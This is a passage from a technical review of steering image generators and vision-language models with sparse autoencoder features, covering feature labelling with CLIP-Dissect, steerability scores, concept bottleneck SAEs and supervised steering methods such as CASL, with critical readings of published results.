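where $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on input $x$. They used the steered pictures as starting points for a separate method of visualising features. After comparing several settings by eye, they chose $\gamma = 50$ for individual channels of the layer and $\gamma = 500$ for SAE features. They attribute the difference to the sparser activations of the SAE.

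A factor of 500 is far larger than the 7.5 that Daujotas used for his icons, yet the reported pictures weren't grainy. Steering a feature for human figures mostly gave uniform grey-blue images, and steering one for diagonal compositions gave grey-beige strokes. Extreme steering can evidently wash out a picture instead of making it noisy. The same multiple of a feature's maximum can also produce edits of very different relative sizes, since a feature's largest contribution may still be tiny compared with the whole activation.

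Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe a similar range problem at the end of generation. Most values in a finished latent lie between −3 and 3, and the autoencoder's decoder is rarely trained on values outside that range. Decoding such values gives oversaturated, overexposed pictures, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski penalised them when optimising a latent. For steered pictures, checking the latent's range before decoding could show whether the damage was already in the latent or arose in the autoencoder.

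### Remedies that would also identify the cause

Rescaling is the easiest remedy to try. After the edit, a researcher would restore the embedding's original length:

$$v' \;\to\; \frac{\|v\|}{\|v'\|}\,v'$$

If restoring the edited vector's original length removes the noise, excess length was the cause; otherwise, the direction is the more likely problem. Visual Sparse Steering already restores the length in classification but doesn't test this on a generator.

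Unit-vector steering has no original length to restore, so the researcher would rescale the vector to the typical length $L$ of real embeddings. At high strengths the offset $b$ has little effect, so rescaling gives almost the same vector, $L\,d_j/\|d_j\|$, whether the strength was 50 or 500. One image per feature would therefore show whether the feature's direction alone produces noise.

Moving the edited embedding towards the average, as Betser and colleagues did in their loop, would restore the shared component as well. For unit-vector steering with $b$ close to $\bar v$, this is equivalent to choosing a lower strength for each feature:

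$$\bar v + c\,(\bar v + \alpha d_j - \bar v) = \bar v + c\alpha\,d_j$$

If pictures stayed noisy after ordinary rescaling but became clean after this correction, the missing average component would be a likely cause of the noise. The correction is less suited to editing photographs, because it weakens the photograph's distinctive content and the edit by the same factor.

Testing each feature at a range of strengths would help too, if the researcher reports each strength relative to both the feature's normal activations and the length of the whole vector. If most features start producing noise at about the same whitened distance from the average, distance is probably the cause. If some produce noise at much smaller distances while others stay clean far outside the normal range, the explanation must also involve what those features do to the picture.

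Researchers can test whether the total disturbance matters by editing fewer layers, positions or steps inside a denoising network. They would compare settings that produce the intended concept equally often, because a weak edit preserves quality by changing little. An unCLIP generator has only one embedding to edit, but researchers could give the decoder the edited version during some steps and the original during the rest. Cleaner images would suggest that the damage builds up over the steps, although the concept might also become weaker.

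Stable Diffusion's embedding noise setting, `noise_level`, provides another test. If raising it makes the pictures less grainy, the decoder was probably following an unusual embedding too closely. The test needs a control with unedited embeddings at the same setting, because the added noise also hides detail that the decoder would otherwise use.

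## Why the concept may appear only partly or not at all

A steered image can be free of noise and still lack the requested concept. The SAE may have no feature for that concept, or it may spread the concept over many features, so editing one changes only part of it. The chosen feature may also have the wrong label, or it may respond to the concept without being able to produce it.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

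People usually choose a feature by looking at what activates it, which depends on the SAE's encoder. The effect of an edit depends instead on the decoder direction $d_j$ and on how the rest of the network responds to it. Training links the encoder and decoder only through reconstruction, so a feature can detect a concept even if later layers don't produce that concept in response to $d_j$.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately in two Gemma 2 language models. In their terms, input features detect patterns in the text, and output features change what the model writes. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if applied directly at the model's final word-prediction step. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20.

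For the output score, they turned the feature up strongly while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round.

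One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Low and medium strengths had no useful effect, and a high strength made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a high strength it only repeated "hair". A user who picks a feature that detects a concept but has little effect on the output may keep raising the strength until the output breaks down, so a badly chosen feature can also lead to noise.

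Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark that rates whether steered text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. The average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the lower SAE scores published with AxBench, but the gains over the researchers' own unfiltered results are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Filtering also leaves out the concepts whose features failed, so it doesn't help someone who wants one of those concepts.

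Other work on language models also suggests that activations predict the effects of steering poorly. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that individual features vary widely in how useful they are for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of steering can change with the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. If the same is true of images, a feature that works on a template picture may fail on a user's photo.

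The gap between what activates a feature and what it causes may be smaller in unCLIP generators. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports that for many features, one explanation fits both. Daujotas edited the finished embedding, which the generator was trained to turn into pictures, so the edit did not pass through any more encoder layers, where it could have lost its effect. Kulkarni and colleagues apparently edited an inner layer, so their edit could have lost its effect in the layers that followed. No experiment has compared the two places with the same generator.

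### How CLIP-Dissect names a feature

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, developed the tool that Kulkarni and colleagues used to label their features. It needs a collection of images, which don't have to have captions, and a list of candidate concepts. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP encodes every image and every candidate, and the tool calculates the inner product of each pair. A high value means that CLIP considers the concept a good description of the image.
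2. The tool records the feature's value on every image.
3. It compares the feature's values with CLIP's results for each candidate and picks the best match.

The comparison in the last step uses a measure called SoftWPMI. For a candidate $t$,

$$\text{sim}(t) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + w_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to candidate $t$, out of all the candidates on the list, for image $x_i$. The weight $w_i$ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the feature most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. Keeping the weights slightly below 1 limits how much one image that doesn't fit can lower the score. The last term lowers the score of candidates that suit many features, such as a word that describes almost any photograph.

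Kulkarni and colleagues use the highest similarity as the feature's interpretability score. A high score means that CLIP's description of the top 100 images fits them well, but the calculation doesn't involve steering.

Two people checked Oikarinen and Weng's labels for 500 random neurons in ordinary image classifiers. The labels fit 65.5% of the neurons, with partial matches counted as half. The figure was 75% for neurons with a similarity score above 0.16 and 53% for the others, so labels with higher scores are more likely to fit, but a low score doesn't mean the label is wrong.

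The labels also describe only a feature's strongest activations. For the most interpretable neurons, the label usually fitted images from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% or 5% were often only loosely related to it.

### When a wrong label looks like failed steering

Oikarinen and Weng give several examples of wrong labels. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "zebra" when it probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detected blue. If someone increased a similar SAE feature labelled "zebra" and got a striped sofa, the steering would seem to have failed even though the feature had worked correctly.

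Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found many such mistakes when a vision-language model labelled features from their top five images. They compared these labels with ones they got by steering. To steer the model, they gave it a blank white image, added a feature's decoder direction inside its image encoder, and asked it to describe the image. For one feature, the label from the top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, tangled branches with dark berries. Birds often sit on branches, so the labelling model had picked the wrong part of the picture.

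One comparison covered the 300 features for which labels from top images and labels from steering differed most in how well they matched the active parts of the images. With Gemma 3's image encoder, labels from top images named an animal instead of the background in 125 cases when the model saw whole images with a heat map, and in 23 when it saw only the active regions. Labels from steering never had this error. However, those 300 features are an extreme sample, and steering gave worse labels by most of the other measures. Labels from top images were more reliable when steering gave a similar label, so using both methods is a sensible check.

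Even a good description of a feature may leave out what distinguishes it from similar ones. Gu and colleagues found features that activate on almost the same parts of the same images but represent different properties, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To test explanations, they showed GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, two similar images and asked which one activated a feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With only a text description, the model was right 59% to 63% of the time on birds and cars, and 71% to 74% on ImageNet. Showing it top-activating examples along with pictures of the feature turned up and down, rather than the examples alone, improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, but by less than three percentage points.

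CLIP-Dissect has a further weakness when the SAE is attached to CLIP. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such explanations, points out that the labels come from CLIP, which is hard to interpret. If CLIP fails to distinguish two concepts, the SAE's features and their labels may also fail to distinguish them. Kulkarni and colleagues tried seven CLIP-like models as labellers for their LLaVA SAE, and the average interpretability score ranged from 0.154 to 0.220.

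A wrong label can affect the steerability score for LLaVA but not for unCLIP. For LLaVA, Kulkarni and colleagues compared the model's one-word answer with the feature's label, so a wrong label can make successful steering look like a failure. For unCLIP, they compared the steered picture with the feature's top 16 images, without using the label. The label still matters to anyone who reads the unCLIP picture grids or chooses a feature by name.

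### The four groups of features

Kulkarni and colleagues sorted all 65,536 features of each SAE into four groups, depending on whether their interpretability and steerability scores were above or below average. They also sorted the LLaVA features with a different steerability cut-off, the average score of CLIP's own neurons without an SAE:

| Group | unCLIP, average | LLaVA, average | LLaVA, neuron baseline |
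|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 30.84% | 36.26% | 17.86% |
| Interpretable only | 14.53% | 19.87% | 9.58% |
| Steerable only | 42.76% | 25.03% | 43.42% |
| High on both | 11.88% | 18.84% | 29.14% |

The proportions depend heavily on the cut-off. Lowering LLaVA's cut-off from 0.232 to 0.173 halved the group low on both and increased the group high on both by more than half. Kulkarni and colleagues reasonably argue that 29% is still a low proportion, but they give no such baseline for unCLIP. Even an excellent SAE would have many features below its own average, so the 11.88% doesn't mean that the other 88% are useless.

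In the unCLIP SAE, 26.4% of features had above-average interpretability and 54.6% had above-average steerability. The share that were high on both was 11.88%, slightly below the 14.4% expected if the scores were unrelated. Of the interpretable features, 45% were steerable, compared with 58% of the rest, so choosing a feature because it had a clear name made success slightly less likely, at least by this measure.

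For LLaVA, by contrast, interpretable features were steerable more often than the rest (49% versus 41%). Part of this difference between LLaVA and unCLIP may come from the scoring, since a bad label can lower both the interpretability and steerability scores of a LLaVA feature but only one of those scores for an unCLIP feature.

We would expect features that detect a concept without producing it to fall in the "interpretable only" group, which contains 9,517 unCLIP features. But a feature could also be there because strength 50 was wrong for it or because its picture came out noisy. The "steerable only" group is three times as large. In this group, a feature's picture resembles the images that activate it, but CLIP-Dissect found no good name for what those images have in common. Someone who browses pictures of features instead of searching by name could still use many of these features.

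Kulkarni and colleagues describe the LLaVA features low on both scores as largely inactive. Yet only four features in the SAE were dead, and, per feature, this group mattered more to reconstruction than any other. These features may encode something the generator requires but that isn't useful to people as a control.

### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, avoided labels by measuring how a feature changes CLIP's own word choices. For each image, they calculated the probability CLIP gave to each word in a 5,000-word vocabulary. They then set one feature to a fixed strength at every position in the image and calculated the probabilities again. The steerability of feature $f$ is the squared change, summed over words $w$ and averaged over the images $I$:

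$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_w \big(\tilde P_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2$$

A feature that moves all the probability onto one word that had almost none before scores close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ such words, the score is about $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. Joseph and colleagues called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which roughly means spreading the probability over fewer than ten words.

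By this definition, 10% to 15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable. In the layer studied most closely, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features passed the threshold at strength 150, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single concept. CLIP's own neurons had a similar success rate, but there are far fewer of them. A sampled quarter of the features could reach about 550 words in the vocabulary, compared with about 50 for a sampled quarter of the neurons.

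The remaining features had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the feature may not affect CLIP's output, it may need to work together with other features, or the vocabulary may lack the right word. They illustrate the last reason with a feature that seems to have a clear meaning but promotes "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" instead of a single word.

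The score would pass a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally, although nobody could use it to add a carrot cleanly. It also doesn't check whether the promoted word matches what activates the feature. Because the score only measures changes in CLIP's word choices, it might miss a feature for fine texture that visibly changes an image. A feature that passes could still give a noisy picture, particularly at strength 150. The 10% to 15% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many features work in an unCLIP generator.

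### Concepts without a feature of their own

Sometimes there is no suitable feature to choose. Kulkarni and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on their LLaVA SAE with five lists of concepts and counted how many concepts on each list they could find among the features:

| List | Concepts | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (colours, textures, objects and scenes) | 1,197 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM (ImageNet-derived) | 4,729 | 72.8% |
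| DECIDER (ImageNet-derived) | 7,827 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28.0% |

The SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on ImageNet pictures, but it had no feature for more than a quarter of the concepts in one ImageNet-derived list and almost half of those in the other. A user who wants a missing concept has to use the nearest feature, which may add only something related. Training can add features for missing concepts, but the concepts must be chosen in advance.

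These percentages are only a rough guide to what the SAE can represent. CLIP-Dissect always picks the best candidate for a feature, even if the match is poor, so a concept may count as found without having a useful feature. If a list includes both "sofa" and "couch", CLIP-Dissect may also pick the same one every time, making the other appear to be missing. Long lists contain more near-synonyms, so some of the fall from 96.3% to 28.0% probably comes from the labelling method.

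A concept may also be missing from the list of labels because the SAE has split it into several features. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest this might explain some of the gaps, but they didn't test it.

### One concept, many features

SAEs tend to divide a broad concept into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In a language model, an SAE might have features for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics as a whole. In an image SAE, a dog might activate features for a breed, for fur and for a dog's face.

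Suppose these three features have values of 4, 3 and 2 in a photograph, and their decoder directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Together they add a vector of length $\sqrt{16 + 9 + 4} \approx 5.4$ to the embedding. Setting the breed feature to zero leaves a length of $\sqrt{9 + 4} \approx 3.6$, about two-thirds of the original. The generator still receives most of the description of a dog, so it may well draw another breed or a vague furry animal. Adding a dog by turning up only the fur feature could fail in a similar way.

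Users can try to compensate by pushing the one feature harder, but this risks moving the embedding outside the generator's normal range. Spreading the same total change across the whole group avoids making any single feature unusually active. If the features normally occur together, the result is also more likely to resemble the embedding of a real picture.

A single concept can involve many features. Joseph and colleagues studied typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture misleads CLIP about what the picture shows. To make CLIP ignore the writing, they switched off 495 of 49,152 features. Accuracy on three test sets rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Some of the 495 may have been unnecessary, because the researchers included every feature whose direction was even loosely similar to one already on the list.

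Gu and colleagues also had to combine features. They wanted to see what a feature of an image encoder's summary vector represents, but their decoder generates images only from the encoder's patch vectors, which describe small regions. So they looked for patch-level features that were active in the image and strongly influenced the summary feature, then moved the patch vectors along a weighted sum of those features' decoder directions. The patch-level features often had different effects when edited alone, but editing them together changed the summary feature more consistently, and the image more stably, than directly following the summary feature's gradient.

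A language-model study, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), suggests a simpler way to find the missing parts. It reports that picking the features with the highest activation statistics doesn't give the best steering. Features whose directions were similar to that of a classifier trained to detect the target tended to steer about equally well, so the paper proposes adding these neighbouring features to the selection.

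### Moving features in groups

In *Case Study*, a follow-up to his first post, Daujotas (2024) applied a similar idea to unCLIP generators. He trained a new SAE on the CLIP embeddings of 5 million images from LAION-2B, a large collection of web images. About 26% of its 81,920 features were dead, and about 60 were active in an average image. It explained 65% of the variance, less than his earlier SAE trained on ImageNet. He thought the LAION images were probably harder to compress because they are more varied.

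Several features often seemed to represent the same thing, such as cats, but he found that each one captured a different nuance. Sparser SAEs used fewer, more generic features for each subject, at the cost of larger reconstruction errors. He therefore kept the detailed features and grouped them separately for each picture:

1. Encode the picture and list its active features, with their values and decoder directions.
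2. Scale every direction to length 1, so that only where it points matters.
3. Sort the directions into $k$ clusters with spherical k-means. This algorithm assigns each direction to the cluster centre it is most closely aligned with, recalculates the centres, and repeats. Features with higher values count for more.
4. Repeat this for a range of values of $k$, and keep the largest $k$ for which the feature values in every cluster add up to at least a threshold $\tau$.

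In symbols, with $A_j$ for the value of feature $j$ and $C_i$ for the $i$-th cluster, the last step chooses

$$k = \max\Big\{k' : \min_i \sum_{j \in C_i} A_j \ge \tau\Big\}$$

The threshold rules out groups that are too weak to have a visible effect. If the feature values in a picture add up to 100, a threshold of 20 allows at most 5 groups, and a threshold of 5 allows at most 20. Daujotas found these two thresholds the most useful. He justified adding up feature values by noting that lower values had weaker effects. Fog became less prominent, and animals shrank until they disappeared.

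The user then controls each group as one unit. If someone multiplies all the values in group $C$ by $1 + \beta$, the decoded embedding changes by

$$\beta \sum_{j \in C} z_j\, d_j$$

so the features keep the proportions they had in the picture. With $\beta = -1$, the whole group disappears, not just its strongest member.

To show what a group of features does, Daujotas added it to a neutral template picture. He first reduced the template's own feature values to a fifth so the new features could override them more easily. Scaling the new features to a constant between 20 and 150 worked well with Kandinsky 2.2, while Stable Cascade, another image generator, needed slightly different settings. Kulkarni and colleagues used a strength of 50, which is within this range, but the same value can have quite different effects in two SAEs.

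Daujotas reports numbers for the SAE, but no success rate for group edits, no ratings of image quality and no comparison with moving a single feature. He chose between training runs by looking at sample pictures, and he concentrated on examples he expected to be interesting. His examples show that groups of features work as controls in some pictures, but we don't know how often they work or whether they reduce noise.

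The method groups features that point in similar directions, so it could separate two parts of a concept whose directions differ, such as a cat's fur and its whiskers. It also uses only features that are already active, so adding a cat to a picture without one requires borrowing a group from another picture. A researcher could test whether grouping helps by editing the same photographs in two ways, moving a single feature in one version and its whole group by the same distance in the other. People could then rate separately how fully the concept appears and how noisy each image is.

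## Does training features on named concepts help?

Moving features in groups only works for concepts that the SAE has already found. With concept supervision, a researcher lists the concepts first and trains a feature for each one. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for an unCLIP generator and got cleaner pictures than with ordinary SAE features, which they say is "likely due to the explicit concept supervision". But they also discarded the weakest SAE features, and on LLaVA that step accounts for the whole gain in average steerability.

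### Building a concept bottleneck SAE

The design borrows from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts and then base their answer on those predictions. Kulkarni and colleagues build their version in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary SAE.
2. Give every feature an interpretability score and a steerability score.
3. Add the two scores, keep the 30,000 features with the highest totals, and delete the others' rows and columns from the encoder and decoder.
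4. Add the concept features and train them while the retained SAE stays frozen.

The list has 4,729 concepts from ImageNet. Before training, the researchers drop every concept that CLIP-Dissect already finds among the retained features, which leaves about 2,170 concept features for the LLaVA SAE.

With $E_r$ and $D_r$ for the retained encoder and decoder, and $E_c$ and $D_c$ for the concept encoder and decoder, the combined model is

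$$z_r = \sigma(E_r(v-b)), \qquad c = E_c(v-b)$$

$$\hat v = D_r z_r + D_c\,\mathrm{top}_k(c) + b$$

The vector $c$ has one value per concept. Only the five largest values contribute to the reconstruction.

Nobody has to label the training images. A small CLIP model compares each image with every concept name, and its predictions $\hat y$ serve as the labels. Training then uses three losses:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \|v - \hat v\|^2$$

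$$L_{\text{int}} = -\sum_m \cos(c_m^3,\, \hat y_m^3), \qquad L_{\text{st}} = -\sum_m \cos(\hat c_m^3,\, \hat y_m^3)$$

Here $c_m$ lists concept $m$'s values across a batch of images, and $\hat y_m$ lists CLIP's predictions for the same images. Both lists are normalised and then cubed, which gives more weight to the images where the concept is strongest. For the last loss, the reconstruction goes back through the concept encoder, giving $\hat c = E_c(\hat v - b)$.

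| Loss | What should match | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, $L_{\text{rec}}$ | The activation and its reconstruction | Concept encoder and decoder |
| Interpretability, $L_{\text{int}}$ | Concept values and CLIP's predictions | Concept encoder only |
| Steerability, $L_{\text{st}}$ | Concepts recovered from the reconstruction and CLIP's predictions | Concept decoder only |

Kulkarni and colleagues don't train the encoder on the steerability loss because doing so could make it worse at interpreting real activations. They minimise the three losses in turn, each with its own optimiser, so they don't have to choose how much weight to give each loss.

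### What the losses leave open

Ordinary SAE training doesn't check whether a feature's decoder direction produces the concept that the feature detects. The steerability loss partly fills this gap. If someone raises concept feature $k$ by $\Delta$, the concept encoder's value for concept $m$ changes by

$$\Delta\; e_m \cdot d_k$$

where $e_m$ is row $m$ of the concept encoder and $d_k$ is the feature's decoder direction. The loss favours directions that raise the value of their own concept.

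But this training doesn't involve the generator, so a direction could raise the encoder's value for "staircase" without making the generator draw one. Training also uses only the activations of real images, never an activation with one feature set to 50.

The losses also don't determine the size of an edit at strength 50. Suppose we multiply the concept encoder by 10 and divide the concept decoder by 10. Every concept value becomes ten times larger and every decoder direction ten times shorter, so the reconstruction stays the same. The other two losses don't change because cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale. But setting a concept feature to 50 now adds a vector a tenth as long.

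Kulkarni and colleagues don't report the lengths of the concept directions. If these are shorter than the SAE's directions, an edit at strength 50 changes the vector less for a concept feature and keeps it closer to the generator's normal range. That alone could make the images cleaner.

### Average scores before and after

The researchers tested the method on unCLIP, the LLaVA model from the earlier experiments, and LLaVA-MORE, which uses DINOv2 instead of CLIP to encode images. They assessed interpretability with the CLIP-Dissect score and a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

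| Model and SAE | CLIP-Dissect | Monosemanticity | Unit-vector steering | White-image steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unCLIP, plain | 0.058 | 0.540 | 0.642 | 0.654 |
| unCLIP, concept bottleneck | 0.092 | 0.594 | 0.659 | 0.664 |
| LLaVA, plain | 0.154 | 0.517 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| LLaVA, concept bottleneck | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE, plain | 0.194 | 0.553 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| LLaVA-MORE, concept bottleneck | 0.291 | 0.598 | 0.192 | 0.189 |

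On unCLIP, steerability rose by only 2.6% with unit-vector steering and 1.5% with white-image steering. The paper's headline figure is a 14.5% average gain in steerability across the three models. That figure seems to be miscalculated, because the 14.0% counted for LLaVA-MORE is the sum of that model's two gains, 7.3% and 6.8%, instead of their average. Correcting this lowers the overall gain to about 12%, most of which comes from LLaVA.

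### Selection or supervision?

For LLaVA, Kulkarni and colleagues also scored each group of features separately:

| Features | CLIP-Dissect | Unit-vector steering | White-image steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plain SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded SAE features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained SAE features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Concept features | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Whole concept bottleneck SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

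The concept features steer better than the discarded features but worse than the retained ones, so adding them lowered the average for unit-vector steering from 0.263 to 0.261. The rise from 0.198 came entirely from discarding features, which the researchers chose partly for their low steerability scores.

The concept features score much higher on interpretability, but they were trained to imitate CLIP's predictions, and the CLIP-Dissect score measures agreement with CLIP. Scoring with seven other CLIP-like models gave the same pattern, though all seven also learned by matching images with text.

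The steering comparison is somewhat unfair to the concept features, because they cover only the concepts that the retained SAE had missed, which are probably harder. In another test, Kulkarni and colleagues trained features for the whole concept list without an SAE. These features scored 0.238 with unit-vector steering, better than the plain SAE's 0.198 but below the retained features' 0.263. This is the best evidence that supervision itself raises the LLaVA score, though part of the gain may come from more accurate labels, which the score depends on.

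Adding the steerability loss raised steerability by 2.9% and left interpretability about the same. The choice of which SAE features to keep mattered much more:

| Score used to choose features | CLIP accuracy on ImageNet after reconstruction | CLIP-Dissect | Unit-vector steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SAE) | 74.07% | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Interpretability | 73.39% | 0.233 | 0.216 |
| Steerability | 70.99% | 0.167 | 0.288 |
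| Both | 73.78% | 0.244 | 0.261 |

All three selected versions include concept features. Selecting by steerability alone gave the best steering and the worst reconstruction.

Choosing how many concept features can be active involves a similar trade-off. With too few, the reconstruction loses information, although three to five were nearly enough to match the plain SAE. With more than about 30, steerability fell. At every setting tested, concept features steered worse than retained SAE features and better than discarded ones.

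One result raises doubts about the LLaVA score. The highest steerability, 0.315, came from a concept bottleneck built on a top-k SAE in which 52,965 of the 65,536 features were dead. Only 12,571 were alive, so at least 17,000 of the 30,000 retained features must have been dead before pruning. (Pruning can revive dead features by removing those that outranked them in the top k.) No image activates a dead feature, so any label it gets is arbitrary, and it's unclear what a match between that label and LLaVA's answer would mean.

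The paper gives no such breakdown for unCLIP. If concept features made up about 7% of the dictionary, as on LLaVA, they would have had to average 0.89 to raise the overall average score from 0.642 to 0.659 by themselves. Even with a feature for each of the 4,729 concepts, they would have had to average 0.77. Selection probably accounts for much of the gain on unCLIP too.

### Why concept features may give cleaner pictures

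The average score mixes noise with content, so the noise could differ visibly even if the score changes little. The published grids include 12 unCLIP pictures from concept features such as "staircase", "superhero", "fire" and "hydrant". Kulkarni and colleagues judged the concept pictures to be better quality, but they didn't count how many were noisy.

If the difference is real, it could come from the named labels or from shorter decoder directions. The comparison is also between concept features and SAE features in general, more than half of which were later discarded. It would be fairer to compare concept features with the retained SAE features, which the researchers' workshop paper also describes as giving coherent pictures.

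The reconstruction loss may also help. Only five concept features are active for each picture, and they have to replace much of what the discarded features supplied. The direction for "fire" may therefore include things that usually appear with fire, such as darkness and smoke, and so point towards something more like a real picture. A plain SAE can spread these details over many narrower features. If this is why the pictures come out clean, features trained without names under the same five-feature limit might also give clean pictures.

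Better reconstruction of the source image could matter only in white-image steering, since unit-vector steering has no source image.

The LLaVA tests can't settle the question for unCLIP, because how well a concept steers LLaVA barely predicts how well it steers unCLIP (a correlation of 0.06). A direct test would add two sets of new features to the same pruned SAE, equal in size and in how many features can be active at once. One set would be trained with all three losses and the other with the reconstruction loss alone. People would then rate the noise in images steered with each set and with the retained SAE features, using vectors of equal length, without knowing which features made each image. If the features trained on reconstruction alone gave equally clean images, concept supervision wouldn't be the cause.

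### Training on the edited picture

Unlike the concept bottleneck SAE, the method that He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, introduced does include the generator in training. They worked with diffusion models for faces, dogs and churches, and trained an SAE on the bottleneck of the U-Net, where the grid is coarsest. They then froze the SAE and learned a linear map for each concept from its code $z$ to a change in the activation $h$:

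$$\Delta h = Wz + b_\Delta$$

The generator draws a picture $x'$ with this change, and the loss compares it with the original $x$:

$$\lambda_1\big(1 - \cos(\Delta I, \Delta T)\big) + \lambda_2\,\|x' - x\|_1$$

$\Delta I$ is the change in the picture's CLIP embedding, and $\Delta T$ is the difference between the text embeddings of two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face". The first term rewards the requested change, and the second penalises every change to the picture. Training updates only the map, using 1,000 real images per concept.

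To steer, He and colleagues pick the feature $j$ with the largest weights in the map and add

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_j z_j$$

where $w_j$ is that feature's column of $W$. The learned column thus replaces the SAE's decoder direction. They apply the edit during the noisier half of the denoising steps.

The main measure was the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR), the average change in the target attribute divided by the average change in all the others. An attribute classifier scored each face before and after the edit to measure these changes. Each test used 32 faces. An identity score measured whether the picture still showed the same person.

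| Attribute | CASL, EPR | Best other method, EPR | CASL, identity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.465 | 3.359 | 0.566 |
| Big nose | 1.060 | 1.035 | 0.761 |
| Young | 1.817 | 1.685 | 0.387 |
| Beard | 2.161 | 2.059 | 0.562 |
| Blond hair | 1.386 | 1.302 | 0.686 |

CASL had the highest ratio for every attribute, but its lead was clear only for smiling; the other leads were small compared with the spread of the results. Passing a face through the generator without any edit gave an identity score of 0.943, so the edits changed more than the target attribute. For "young", two of the five other methods preserved identity better than CASL, and two more came within 0.1 of its score.

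None of the competing methods used an unsupervised SAE, so the experiment doesn't show that supervision improved the SAE's features. He and colleagues also chose the steering strength for each concept by eye, looking for a visible change that kept the picture realistic. They don't report how many pictures came out noisy.

Even with supervision, a single feature captured only part of a concept. The top feature for smiling distinguished smiling faces from others with 67% accuracy, and the top 16 together reached 99%. But editing several features for smiling at once made the edits less precise, especially at high strengths.

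### A retest against plain feature selection

In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) compared CASL with four methods that select features from a fixed unsupervised SAE and steer with its decoder directions. One is Baker's own method, ESSI, which uses simple classifiers to find a small set of features for a concept. Another is the selection procedure of SAeUron, an unsupervised method for removing concepts. Baker tested all five on removing or inserting 20 kinds of object in SDXL Turbo, running for a single denoising step.

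The removal score is the average of two shares: target pictures that no longer show the object, and other pictures whose object is still recognisable. Leaving every picture unchanged scores about 0.5. FID here measures how far all the pictures moved from the unedited ones. These are the results with strengths chosen by a search:

| Method | Removal score | FID | Insertion EPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 0.911 | 10.4 | 2.64 |
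| SAeUron's selection | 0.960 | 15.1 | 2.48 |
| CASL, same block as the others | 0.502 | 48.5 | 0.51 |
| CASL, bottleneck | 0.496 | 79.4 | 0.63 |

CASL did worst on every measure. Its FID varied oddly between objects, which the average doesn't show. The split is clearest when strengths are set automatically instead of by search. For 13 of the 20 objects, the edit in the shared block had almost no effect, with an FID below 5. For the other seven, the FID was above 200.

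CASL's poor insertion results may have more to do with its edit formula than with supervision. The edit is proportional to $z_j$, so it does nothing where the chosen feature is inactive, and a feature for horses is probably inactive in a picture without a horse. The selection methods insert objects by adding a decoder direction whether or not the feature is active.

Baker also cautions that the test differed a lot from the original, with a different generator, one denoising step and far more varied concepts than facial attributes. The CASL paper gives no optimiser or learning rate for the concept map, so Baker tried 34 combinations of settings, and none worked well. The test supports careful feature selection more strongly than it counts against supervision. It shows that well-chosen features from an ordinary SAE can remove objects while changing other pictures little.

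### Giving each concept one feature

Supervision does better in a direct comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, started from an unsupervised SAE on one block of the U-Net and fine-tuned it so that each of 20 objects and 50 styles had its own feature. They assigned each concept to the feature that already responded to it most distinctively. The new loss is

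$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} + \beta\,(L_{\text{CA}} + \eta\, L_{\text{DC}}) + \lambda L_1$$

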